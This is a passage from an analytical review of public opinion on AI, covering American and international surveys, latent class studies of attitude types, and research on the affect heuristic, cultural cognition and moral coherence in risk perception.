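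His argument does less to settle whether a powerful AI would be dangerous. He treats warnings about superintelligence as either superstition or salesmanship, which follows from his low opinion of what the systems can do. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a 2026 review on the Effective Altruism Forum, came from an admirer who had just finished a course on AI strategy and thought Doctorow was wrong to call the risk an invention. A hospital can lay off its radiologists for a program that misses tumours in the same year that a laboratory builds a system it can't control, so people who worry about one have no logical reason to dismiss the other.

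## Does the wider public split into the same two camps?

Commentators such as Doctorow publish their reasoning, so readers can check how they get from one claim about AI to another. Most people never write theirs down, so researchers have to rely on surveys. Polls show fairly well how many people think well or badly of AI, but they rarely show whether the people who think AI is harmful also think it is weak or overpriced, because pollsters usually publish the results for each question separately.

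### More worry than excitement

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys for the website Our World in Data. All five used probability samples, in which pollsters choose people at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. Quinnipiac University phoned randomly generated numbers. The Pew Research Center, Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos surveyed standing panels recruited mostly by writing to random addresses.

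| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | View of AI, with a middle answer | 9% positive, a larger share negative |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | View of AI | More people negative than positive |
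| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 37% in the middle, 9% more excited |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

The positive share ranges from 9 to 42 percent, mostly because the polls offered different answers. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and more than a third did. Ipsos made them choose between good and bad, so people with mixed feelings had to pick whichever was closer. Very few of the 42 percent who picked "good" felt strongly about it, as only 2 percent of the whole sample called AI "extremely good" for society, while 17 percent called it "extremely bad".

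Chance can't explain the negative results either. The two sides in Quinnipiac's poll were 21 points apart, whereas a random sample of 1,400 people usually lands within about three points of the true figure, or somewhat further off once the pollster has weighted the answers to match the population.

When Pew first asked its question, in November 2021, about two people were more concerned than excited for every one who was more excited than concerned. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples such as recognising speech or pictures. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so many people were probably thinking of something like the voice assistant on a phone. Part of the change may therefore be because people now think of different things when they hear "artificial intelligence".

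Quinnipiac (2026) found a shift in the same direction over a shorter period. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 percent in April 2025 to 64 percent, while the share expecting more good than harm fell from 32 to 27 percent. That is a large change for less than a year, especially since people already knew what chatbots were.

### A poll that found an even split

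Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported that 46 percent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45 percent unfavourably in early October. A month earlier, Navigator had found 42 percent favourable and 51 percent unfavourable. If these figures are right, the public is evenly divided, and Roser's claim that the wording hardly matters to the overall picture is too strong.

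Navigator asked for a view of AI in general, without mentioning society. The Ipsos poll from the same month shows how much that wording can matter, because it asked the same people about AI's effect on society and on them personally. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57 percent said AI was bad for society and 42 percent good, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally and 49 percent bad. Navigator's result looks a lot like the second of these. More than half of its respondents use AI every week, and people asked for an opinion of AI may well think first of their own use of it, such as getting help with an email.

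Some of the change between September and October may also be due to chance. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the gap between favourable and unfavourable answers could easily move by eight points without any change in public opinion, and it actually moved by ten. Results for smaller groups vary even more. Navigator's figures for men aged 55 and over moved by 22 points in a month, which seems too much to be entirely a real change in their views.

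Poll results also depend on how pollsters find people. Volunteers who join survey websites for small payments may differ from everyone else, and some click through without reading the questions. Roser cites a poll of volunteers in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 percent. Weighting can correct for having too few old people in a sample, but not for answers people didn't mean.

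One even result doesn't outweigh five random samples, especially when the same pollster had found a nine-point deficit the month before. But the Ipsos answers suggest that the public is much more evenly split about AI in their own lives than about AI in society.

### Is the public polarising?

The American figures look more like a general shift towards worry than polarisation, in which the numbers of enthusiasts and opponents would both grow while the middle emptied. On Quinnipiac's education question, the hopeful share shrank as the worried share grew. Roser also found that around one in ten Democrats and a similar share of Republicans were enthusiasts, and the parties were only seven points apart in concern.

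Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. Besides the 17 percent who call it extremely bad for society, 15 percent told Ipsos that it is extremely bad for them personally, while 3 percent said it is extremely good for them. So the public may include enough strong opponents to resemble a camp, but hardly enough strong enthusiasts.

The public also doesn't seem to know much about the people who lead the argument. Navigator found that 65 percent of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83 percent with Dario Amodei. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are much better known, but for reasons that go back long before ChatGPT. People can't easily take sides in a dispute between leaders they haven't heard of, though they may agree with one of them without knowing it.

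Views also change with the subject. In Quinnipiac's poll, the public was almost evenly divided on health care, with 45 percent expecting more harm and 43 percent more good, but 64 percent expected more harm in education. At least 19 percent of people must therefore have expected more harm in education but not in health care. The true share is probably higher, because some people will have had the opposite combination.

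Most of the harms people worry about are ones that only a capable AI could cause. In an Ipsos poll, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, which it couldn't do unless it could write working programs. The poll also found that 65 percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. This is weaker evidence of belief in AI's abilities because, as Doctorow argues, an employer can replace someone with a system that does the job badly. But it would be strange to expect mass job losses from a technology you thought was useless.

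Thirty-three percent saw a high risk of human extinction. In September Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and by Roser's account 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73 percent of Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair, but it doesn't mean that 73 percent expect extinction, since a person can be somewhat concerned about a house fire and still think one very unlikely. The two polls are compatible, and in both many people take seriously a danger that depends on AI becoming extremely powerful.

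The typical worried American therefore sounds more like the populists and safety advocates, who think AI can do a great deal and dislike the consequences, than like Ed Zitron, who thinks it can't do what its sellers promise.

### What people think AI can do

A few polls have asked about ability directly. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, from July 2026, 33 percent of Americans said that AI thinks better than the average person, 29 percent said worse and 25 percent said about the same. Answers varied with the kind of thinking. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44 percent thought AI was better than people and 18 percent thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33 percent said better and 28 percent worse, while on creativity 25 percent said better and 37 percent worse.

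Some of the other answers show how easily a question about AI can turn into a question about politics. About half of the public thought AI was a better thinker than Donald Trump, and about half thought it was better than Joe Biden. Democrats were much more likely to say that AI was smarter than Republicans than to say that it was smarter than Democrats, and Republicans did the reverse. The questions about kinds of reasoning are a safer guide to what people think of AI's abilities.

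The July and October polls together allow a rough test of whether unfavourable views of AI go together. In these polls, 29 percent of people thought AI was worse at thinking than the average person, and 57 percent thought it was bad for society. Even if everyone in the first group were also in the second, they would make up only about half of it, leaving 28 percent of the public who think AI is bad for society but don't rate its thinking below the average person's.

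This limit is rough. The polls questioned different people three months apart, and YouGov draws on volunteers, though it selects and weights them to match the population. Comparing AI with the average person also sets a low bar for some purposes. Someone could rate AI above the average person and still think it far too weak to replace a radiologist, which is closer to what Doctorow believes. A higher bar would count more people as sceptics and loosen the limit.

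The same method can't show how many people do hold matching views. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in August of that year that 32 percent of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be positive. Almost the same share, 33 percent, later said AI thinks better than the average person, but the two groups could consist of entirely different people. To find out how much they overlap, researchers need to compare each respondent's answers to both questions.

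### How latent class analysis finds types of people

Latent class analysis is a statistical method that finds groups of people who answer many questions in similar patterns. The groups are called "latent", or hidden, because researchers infer them from the answers instead of asking respondents which group they belong to.

In November 2023, Beatrice Magistro, now at Northeastern University, and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians through YouGov (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*). They asked whether AI would mostly help workers or replace them, whether it would raise or lower wages, and whether firms would hire more or fewer people.

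An example with invented numbers shows the principle. Imagine that the population contains two equally large types, the gloomy and the hopeful, and that members of each type answer "yes" to three questions with these probabilities:

| Question | Gloomy type | Hopeful type |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI replace workers more than it helps them? | 90% | 20% |
| Will it lower wages? | 80% | 30% |
| Will it reduce hiring? | 80% | 10% |

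A woman answers yes, yes and no. A gloomy person would have a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 14.4 percent, chance of giving these answers, and a hopeful person a 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 5.4 percent, chance. Since the two types are equally common, the chance that she is gloomy is 14.4 / (14.4 + 5.4), or about 73 percent. If she had said yes three times, the chance would have been 99 percent.

In a real survey nobody knows the sizes of the types or the probabilities in the table, so the computer starts with random guesses. It uses them to work out how likely each person is to belong to each type, as above. It then treats those results as provisional memberships and recalculates the sizes and probabilities from them. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. A bad first guess can lead to a poor solution, so researchers run the procedure hundreds of times from different starting points and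 keep the solution that makes the observed answers most probable.

Multiplying the probabilities, as the example does, is correct only if a person's answers are unrelated to one another once you know the person's type. Among the gloomy, someone who expects lower wages must be no more likely than the rest to expect less hiring. The types have to explain all of the connection between the answers. The method is therefore well suited to looking for packages, which are sets of answers that go together for some reason the separate questions don't show.

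The researchers must also choose how many types to look for. They usually try one, then two, then three or more, and compare how well each solution fits the data. Adding types always improves the fit, so the usual measures subtract a penalty for each one added. The researchers still have to judge whether another type is worth having.

### Four beliefs about AI and work

Magistro and colleagues settled on four types. Complementers see AI as a tool that enhances what workers can do. Substituters expect it to replace workers. Skeptics doubt it will have the promised effects, and Uncertains haven't made up their minds.

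Only two of these four groups resemble sides in an argument. Skeptics in this sense have something in common with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow change, or with Gary Marcus, who thinks the systems are weak, but people can doubt that AI will transform the economy without thinking it harmful. If anything, someone who expects little from AI has less reason than a Substituter to fear for workers. Skeptics would hold the unfavourable package, in which AI is both weak and very harmful, only if they were as pessimistic as the Substituters for other reasons.

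The types do predict what people want from government. Substituters were significantly more likely than others to support restrictions on immigration, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. The link to immigration is surprising, but people who think jobs are running out may want fewer competitors for them, whether human or machine. Magistro doesn't offer this explanation.

*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a study of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, reports that a significant portion of the public sees AI as a threat that will both harm consumers and replace workers. People with these beliefs preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. The paper also argues that these beliefs already follow party lines. If so, the similar levels of worry in the two American parties may not last.

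Politicians and the public may hold different sets of beliefs about AI. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* used latent class analysis on parallel surveys of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought that technology complements workers, and they favoured long-term policies. Citizens were more likely to think that it replaces workers and to want short-term protection against harm. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the two groups' make-up. Politicians were more doubtful of the economic benefits in places affected by earlier waves of automation, so seeing the effects first-hand may influence their views.

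These surveys are limited as evidence about AI in 2026. The American and Canadian one is three years old, from a time when people knew AI mainly for ChatGPT's ability to write essays. Its types also concern only the economy, so a parent who dreads what chatbots will do to teenagers could be a Complementer. Magistro, Sophie Borwein of the University of British Columbia and Michael Alvarez of Caltech now have a grant to track the beliefs over two years, which should show whether people stay in their types as the technology changes.

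### Four levels of worry

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) did a similar analysis of attitudes to AI's wider effects, using the answers of 5,255 American adults whom Pew surveyed in August 2024. The three, civil engineers at Texas State University, wanted to know whether worry about AI goes with worry about dangerous driving. They first grouped people by their answers to nine questions. Six asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. The other three asked about excitement or concern in general, trust in AI to make important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough.

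People's answers to the six risk questions did go together, but only moderately. Rafe and colleagues measured the link between each pair of questions on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect one), and pairs of risks scored between 0.33 and 0.45. Someone very concerned about privacy was likely to be very concerned about inaccuracy, but there were plenty of exceptions. The links between the risks and trust in AI were much weaker, between 0.13 and 0.18.

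Rafe and colleagues then found four classes. The last column of the table shows answers about whether AI or humans would drive better, from 1 (AI much better) to 4 (humans much better). The researchers did not use these answers for the sorting.

| Class | Share of adults | Answers on the six risks | Trust and excitement | AI or human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Mostly "extremely concerned" | 79% distrust AI, 73% more concerned than excited | 2.42 |
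| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Mostly "very concerned" | 68% distrust AI, 54% more concerned than excited | 2.47 |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Mostly "somewhat concerned" | 46% distrust AI, 35% unsure | 2.64 |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread out, often little concern | 38% trust AI, 44% more excited than concerned | 2.32 |

The paper argues that the classes are different kinds of people, not just people with different amounts of worry. The table makes that hard to accept for most of the classes. The first three are "extremely", "very" and "somewhat" concerned about more or less everything, so they seem to differ only in degree. The fourth is more distinct, since its members are the most likely to trust AI and to be excited about it, but even among them fewer than half are more excited than concerned.

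The researchers used judgment in settling on four classes. The fit kept improving up to seven classes, the most they tried, but they chose four because the gains were shrinking and the fifth class would have contained only 1.5 percent of the sample. If the public had formed one big group at each end with few people between them, two classes would probably have been enough. The lack of a natural stopping point is what one would expect if worry varies gradually from person to person.

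The questionnaire's format may also have made people look more consistent than they are. The six risk questions shared a five-point scale, and some respondents to any such list give the same answer to every question. In the Extreme Alarm class, the chance of answering "extremely concerned" was 94 percent for impersonation and for privacy. Some of these people are surely that worried about both, but others may have answered in a hurry. Rafe and colleagues found that in 26 of 36 pairs of questions, answers were still related within a class, although the method requires them to be independent. They attributed this partly to the shared answer scale.

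Another limit is that none of the nine questions asked about benefits, so people who think AI is both dangerous and wonderful could report only the danger. An earlier study by Bao and colleagues, which Rafe and colleagues compare with their own, asked 2,700 American adults about both dangers and benefits in 2020. It found five groups, none of them purely positive. The largest were negative (33 percent) and ambivalent (28.5 percent). So the shortage of enthusiasts isn't due only to the lack of questions about benefits.

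In this survey, how worried people were about AI had almost no relation to whether they thought it could drive. The Extreme Alarm class had the second-highest opinion of AI as a driver, not the lowest, as you would expect if views of ability and harm went together. Its average answer was almost the same as that of the AI Ambivalent class, which was at the opposite end on every risk, and the difference is small enough to be chance. The Moderate Skeptics, whose worries were mild, were the most sceptical about AI's driving. All the averages are close to the middle of the scale, so the order of the classes doesn't mean much.

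### Seeing great benefits and great risks

Some people who fear AI also expect a lot of good from it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) allowed for this in *Beyond Killer Robots* by measuring expected benefits and risks separately. They surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries early in 2026, using Ipsos' online panels with quotas for age, sex and region. People rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements about benefits, for example that AI would bring significant economic growth to their country and that it would help humanity deal with threats to its existence. Four more statements covered risks, including mass unemployment, loss of control over our lives, and threats to humanity from unchecked development.

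The average answers in eight of the nine countries were:

| Country | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.00 | 5.12 |
| Spain | 4.69 | 5.28 |
| United States | 4.55 | 5.30 |
| Italy | 4.45 | 4.99 |
| United Kingdom | 4.37 | 5.39 |
| France | 4.25 | 5.43 |
| Germany | 4.25 | 4.91 |
| Finland | 4.11 | 5.07 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so in all eight countries the average person leaned towards agreeing with both sets of statements, though more strongly with the one about risks. If people had treated the two sets as opposites, so that a 5 for benefits meant a 3 for risks, the American average for risks would have been 3.45, but it was 5.30.

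High averages for both benefits and risks don't rule out two camps, because the people who see the greatest benefits might still see somewhat smaller risks than others do. Jungherr and colleagues provide one indirect clue. They also asked how appropriate people found six military uses of AI, such as analysing satellite images and destroying enemy units without human intervention. As they had predicted, people who saw more benefits in AI supported these uses more, by nearly half a point for each point on the benefit scale. But contrary to their prediction, among people who were equal in perceived benefits and the other views measured, those who saw more risk were also slightly more supportive.

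People with high risk scores were no less keen than others on giving AI to the army, though they should have been if the scores simply measured dislike of AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who think AI is dangerous may want their own country to have it before another does, or a high score may mean that a person thinks AI is important, for good and ill. Their survey can't show which is right, but either way the result is evidence against a single scale running from love to hate.

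A British survey asked about this more directly. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 whether they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and, separately, whether they felt worried about the potential risks. Of these adults, 77 percent were enthusiastic and 70 percent were worried. The two figures add up to 147 percent, so at least 47 percent of the sample must have been both.

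Most people may have been both enthusiastic and worried, but these results don't prove it. At most 30 percent can have been enthusiastic without being worried, because only 30 percent weren't worried. Likewise, at most 23 percent can have been worried without being enthusiastic. People with only one of the two feelings therefore made up at most 53 percent. If the two feelings were unrelated, about 54 percent would have had both.

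The British respondents were volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 93 percent of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58 percent of people in the UK in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite. The questions were also about chatbots, which people can try for themselves, rather than AI as a whole. A random sample would very likely be less enthusiastic, so it might include fewer people with both feelings. But Americans' answers to Ipsos about personal and social effects suggest that mixed views aren't limited to British survey-takers.

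### What a full test would look like

None of the question sets that Rafe, Jungherr and Enock used covers whether AI companies will earn back what investors have spent. Jungherr and colleagues' statement about economic growth comes closest, but a technology can help a country's economy grow even if its makers go bankrupt, as happened with Britain's railways. These surveys therefore provide the least evidence on the commercial claim.

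To test the two packages directly, a pollster could ask the same people one question about each claim. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) is a good model for the first. On 21 November YouGov asked Americans whether AI will be able to solve mathematical problems that the best human mathematicians can't. The question names a task with a clear standard of success and doesn't imply that success would be good or bad, so an enthusiast and a person terrified of AI could both say yes. For the second claim, the pollster could ask whether today's leading AI companies will be worth more or less in five years. The Ipsos question about society would work for the third.

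The researchers would then count how many people gave each of the eight combinations of answers and compare the result with what chance would produce. If half the public said yes to each question and the answers were unrelated, each combination would contain 12.5 percent of people, so a quarter of the public would hold one of the two packages by chance. Only a share well above that would show that the claims go together. This baseline depends on how many people say yes to each question. If 80 percent said yes to the first, 50 percent to the second and 40 percent to the third, 16 percent would hold the favourable package and 6 percent the unfavourable one by chance.

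Such a survey should also let people say that they don't know. In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, only 698 of the 1,000 Americans rated all four of the benefit statements. The others said they couldn't assess at least one, even though the statements were about fairly familiar things such as economic growth and elections. Far more people would presumably have no view on what a private company in San Francisco will be worth in 2031. If a pollster made them guess, many of their answers might just reflect whether they like AI.

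## Why would one feeling settle several separate questions?

One possible answer is what psychologists call the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing by one overall feeling that it is good or bad. If many people judge AI this way, their answers about its abilities, profits and harms will tend to match, even if they have never thought about how the three are connected.

Alternatively, people may believe whatever suits their group's values, or adjust their view of the facts to fit their sense of right and wrong. Researchers developed these ideas by studying subjects such as nuclear power, nanotechnology and the death penalty, mostly long before ChatGPT, so it is unclear how well they apply to AI.

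### Risks, benefits and liking

People who think an activity brings great benefits usually think it carries little risk. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, thought this odd, because risk and benefit probably go together in the real world. Societies put up with dangerous things that are useful and tend to ban dangerous things that aren't, so few activities should be both very risky and useless.

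An earlier study by Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people saw low risks and high benefits in the activities they liked. But careful reasoning could produce the same pattern. If people subtract the benefits when asked about risks, and subtract the risks when asked about benefits, their two answers will be opposites whatever they feel.

Finucane and colleagues reasoned that hurried people have less time for such calculations and must rely more on feeling. They asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate 23 things, including cars, cigarettes and chemical plants, on a scale from 1 to 7. The students rated the whole list once for risk and once for benefit. About half could take as long as they liked, and the others had 5.2 seconds for each item, with a countdown on the screen.

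The researchers then calculated each student's correlation between risk and benefit, which runs from −1, when one always falls as the other rises, to +1, when they always rise together. The average was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others. That is a small difference between two small groups. If time pressure had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large in the expected direction about one time in twenty.

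The effect looks stronger across different people's ratings of the same thing. Among the hurried students, those who saw more benefit in alcoholic drinks tended to see less risk in them, with a correlation of −0.71. Among the unhurried students, the correlation was 0.07, so those who saw more benefit thought alcohol about as dangerous as everyone else did. The average correlation across all 23 items was −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without it.

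Most people answer opinion polls quickly, so polls are probably closer to the hurried condition. A columnist who spends a week on an article has time to get past a first impression. The affect heuristic should therefore explain quick survey answers better than it explains published arguments, although a columnist may use the extra time to defend a first impression.

In their other experiment, Finucane and colleagues tried to change people's feelings directly. They asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Each student received only one kind of text, which described either high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits.

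The low-risk text on nuclear power described the industry's safety record and the federal regulators at every plant, and gave no information about how useful nuclear power is. Reading it lowered the average rating of risk from 7.48 to 6.61, as one would expect, but also raised the average rating of benefit from 5.25 to 6.02.

Individual students were less predictable than the averages. The texts changed the judgement they were about, in the intended direction, only half the time. In those cases, the other judgement moved as the theory predicts 45 percent of the time, stayed the same in 31 percent of cases and moved the wrong way in 23 percent. So the tendency is real, but knowing what a particular person thinks about AI's uses isn't enough to predict with confidence what she thinks about its dangers.

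### A larger replication

Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment on information with the same texts and many more people, combining American and British online samples for a total of 1,552 adults. The table shows how far people's ratings moved on the question that the text didn't address.

| What people read | Judgement the text didn't address | Average change on a ten-point scale | Change the theory predicts |
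|---|---|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefits | −1.01 | Down |
| The risks are low | Benefits | +0.74 | Up |
| The benefits are high | Risks | −0.62 | Down |
| The benefits are low | Risks | −0.14 | Up |

Three of the four results support the theory. In the other, people who read that a technology was not very useful lowered their opinion of its benefits but did not come to think it more dangerous. The original experiment had shown signs of the same result for nuclear power and food preservatives.

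Efendić and colleagues suggest that talk of danger may stir up more feeling than talk of limited usefulness. Alternatively, people may know that useless things are rarely very dangerous. Efendić and colleagues also point out that neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that feeling causes the link, because some other mental process could produce the same ratings. People may take "risky" to mean little more than "bad" and "beneficial" little more than "good", in which case the two questions are more alike than they look.

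Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested whether people see riskier activities as less beneficial only because they rate risks and benefits together and compare them. They showed young Swedish adults a list of 64 activities, from playing chess to taking ecstasy. Some rated only the risks, some only the benefits and some both. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings across the activities was −0.86 when different people rated the risks and the benefits, and −0.85 when the same people rated both, so comparison can't be the cause.

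That doesn't prove that feeling is the cause, because people may have good reason to rate ecstasy as riskier and less beneficial than a book. But in a further study of university students, Skagerlund and colleagues found that the strength of the link varied from person to person and was most closely tied to cognitive reflection, the ability to notice and override a quick wrong answer.

### Could one feeling produce a package?

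Applied to AI, these experiments suggest that a report of a chatbot harming a teenager would make people think chatbots are less useful, even if the report had nothing to do with usefulness. But a report that chatbots had failed to make offices more productive shouldn't make people think chatbots are more dangerous. So critics may be wrong to hope that disappointing products will make people think worse of AI's social effects.

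The experiments did not ask about ability or profit, so extending their results to all three claims requires a further assumption. That assumption is easier to justify for profit, since people often hope that a company they dislike will fail, and this hope can influence their forecasts. It is harder to justify for ability, which isn't clearly good or bad. Someone who dislikes AI might underrate its abilities, as people underrate a rival's talents, but she might also dislike it because she thinks it can do her job. Safety advocates feel very negative about where AI is heading, yet they rate its abilities higher than almost anyone else does.

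Even if one feeling influences all three answers, its influence must be strong to produce many packages. Suppose that everyone leans towards yes or no on each claim, that half the public leans each way, and that only a feeling about AI connects the answers. The table shows how far the share of people holding a package rises above the quarter expected by chance, assuming that opinions follow a bell curve.

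| Correlation between the feeling and each answer | Correlation between any two answers | Share of people holding either package |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 29% |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 70% |

The middle column is the square of the first because two answers are linked only through the feeling. A feeling that affected everyone's answers only slightly would therefore barely show up in a survey. For half the public to hold a package, the correlation between the feeling and each answer would have to be about 0.7, which is high for a single feeling.

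The affect heuristic predicts that enthusiasts will underestimate AI's dangers because they like it, and that opponents will underestimate its benefits because they don't. These errors may not be equally easy to cause, however. In the replication, texts about high risk changed judgements of benefit by about a third more than texts about low risk did, so alarming news may lower people's opinion of AI's usefulness more than reassuring news raises it.

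### The same information, opposite reactions

The affect heuristic doesn't explain why people feel differently about the same technology. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues looked for an explanation in people's values. They use "cultural cognition" to mean people's tendency to form factual beliefs about risks that suit their view of how society should be organised.

Kahan and colleagues place people on two scales. One runs from individualists, who want people to look after themselves without interference, to communitarians, who care more about the common good. The other runs from hierarchs, who are comfortable with differences of rank, to egalitarians, who want more equality. Individualists tend to dismiss warnings about technology because the warnings could justify restricting markets. Hierarchs tend to dismiss the warnings because they hear them as criticism of the people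 in charge. Egalitarians and communitarians are more willing to believe that an industry is dangerous because they already think of industry as unequal or selfish.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this on nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Hardly anyone had an opinion about it, and in December 2006 more than 80 percent of their American sample had heard little or nothing about it. Public opinion researchers commonly expected support to grow as people learned more, because the few who knew about nanotechnology liked it.

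About 1,500 people read only a two-sentence definition. About 350 others also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then compared the risks and benefits on a scale from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater).

| Values | Definition only | Definition and balanced information | Change |
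|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The information moved people with different values in opposite directions. These shifts cancelled out in the averages, so the last row appears to show no effect. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians held much the same view before reading the information, but were 0.24 apart afterwards.

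The changes were small. A change of 0.16 is equivalent to 16 people in every hundred moving one step along the scale while the rest stay where they were. The informed group was also small once the researchers divided it into four types, and they used a more lenient statistical test that looks for a difference in only one direction. The experiment is good evidence that balanced information doesn't always bring people together, but weaker evidence of how far it drives them apart.

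People who know more about a technology may approve of it for reasons other than their knowledge. In a study by Kahan and colleagues, 81 percent of people already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits greater than its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and the internet, which learning about nanotechnology can't explain. The researchers concluded that other factors, including individualist values, made people both curious about nanotechnology and relaxed about risk.

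Calling this "group loyalty" goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the questionnaire measured values and nobody in the experiment learned what their friends or political leaders thought. Nor does this explanation fully replace the affect heuristic. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues found that feeling largely drove people's views of nanotechnology's risks. Values may determine which feeling a person has, and that feeling may then settle the separate questions about risk and benefit.

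### Cultural values and AI

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues took a similar approach to AI in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). In the spring of 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just taken a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and "techno-skepticism", a distrust of new technology. Then they asked whether AI would benefit the respondent and society, and whether people should use it, manage it carefully and have the government regulate it.

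Values helped a good deal in predicting the answers. The researchers' statistical model accounted for about 27 percent of the differences in how much people expected to gain from AI personally. When they removed the link from values to opinions, leaving traits such as age, sex, income and politics, the figure fell to 13 percent. Part of this improvement is unsurprising, because one of the statements that measured techno-skepticism was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and people who agree with that are unlikely to be keen on AI.

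As expected, individualists were more favourable to AI. Egalitarians were too, although they are usually wary of new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have seen automated decisions as a check on human prejudice. The study came before ChatGPT, and before most Americans had heard of the companies that now dominate the argument, so the result may no longer hold.

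The egalitarian result shows a weakness in the cultural account. The account predicts that people with different values will move apart as they learn about a technology, but it can't reliably predict which side each group will take. It could easily have explained egalitarian hostility to AI as well, so without predictions made in advance, it risks explaining the result whichever side each group takes.

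The survey also found limits to how well one attitude predicts the others. People who expected AI to be beneficial were much more likely to support its use, but this expectation was a far weaker predictor of whether they wanted rules for it. The Georgia Tech students' support for using AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's on a five-point scale, yet they were just as favourable to government regulation. Older and more conservative people were less favourable to AI in general but more favourable to using it to predict crime and control weapons, which suggests that they were judging the uses and not only the technology.

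Critics often say that people who work in AI believe in its benefits because they profit from it. The evidence is mixed. The students were more likely than the public to think that AI benefits society, but slightly less likely to think so of the systems that recommend news and products, which make a lot of money. Most of the students worked in computing and only about one in eight directly in AI, so the result is weak evidence about the founders of AI companies.

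The cultural account predicts the same error in both camps. Enthusiasts and opponents should both accept the information that suits them, so they should disagree more after reading the same balanced article. In the nanotechnology experiment, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians moved by the same amount in opposite directions, though the exact match was partly luck with samples of this size.

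### When something wrong must also fail

In 2015 Nebraska's legislature abolished the death penalty over the governor's veto. One argument for abolition was that executions were wrong and didn't deter crime. The governor replied that executions agreed with Catholic teaching and kept the public safe. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, use the case to illustrate how rarely people admit that a policy might be right but have drawbacks, or be wrong but effective.

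In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) asked more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching school students about condoms. People said how right or wrong each act was in itself, whatever its consequences, then answered factual questions, such as whether executions deter crime and how often courts convict the innocent. On all four issues, the more immoral people thought an act was, the less benefit and more harm they expected from it.

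The same thing happened with an imaginary case in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. People who thought pushing him was immoral also thought he was less likely to stop the trolley and would suffer more.

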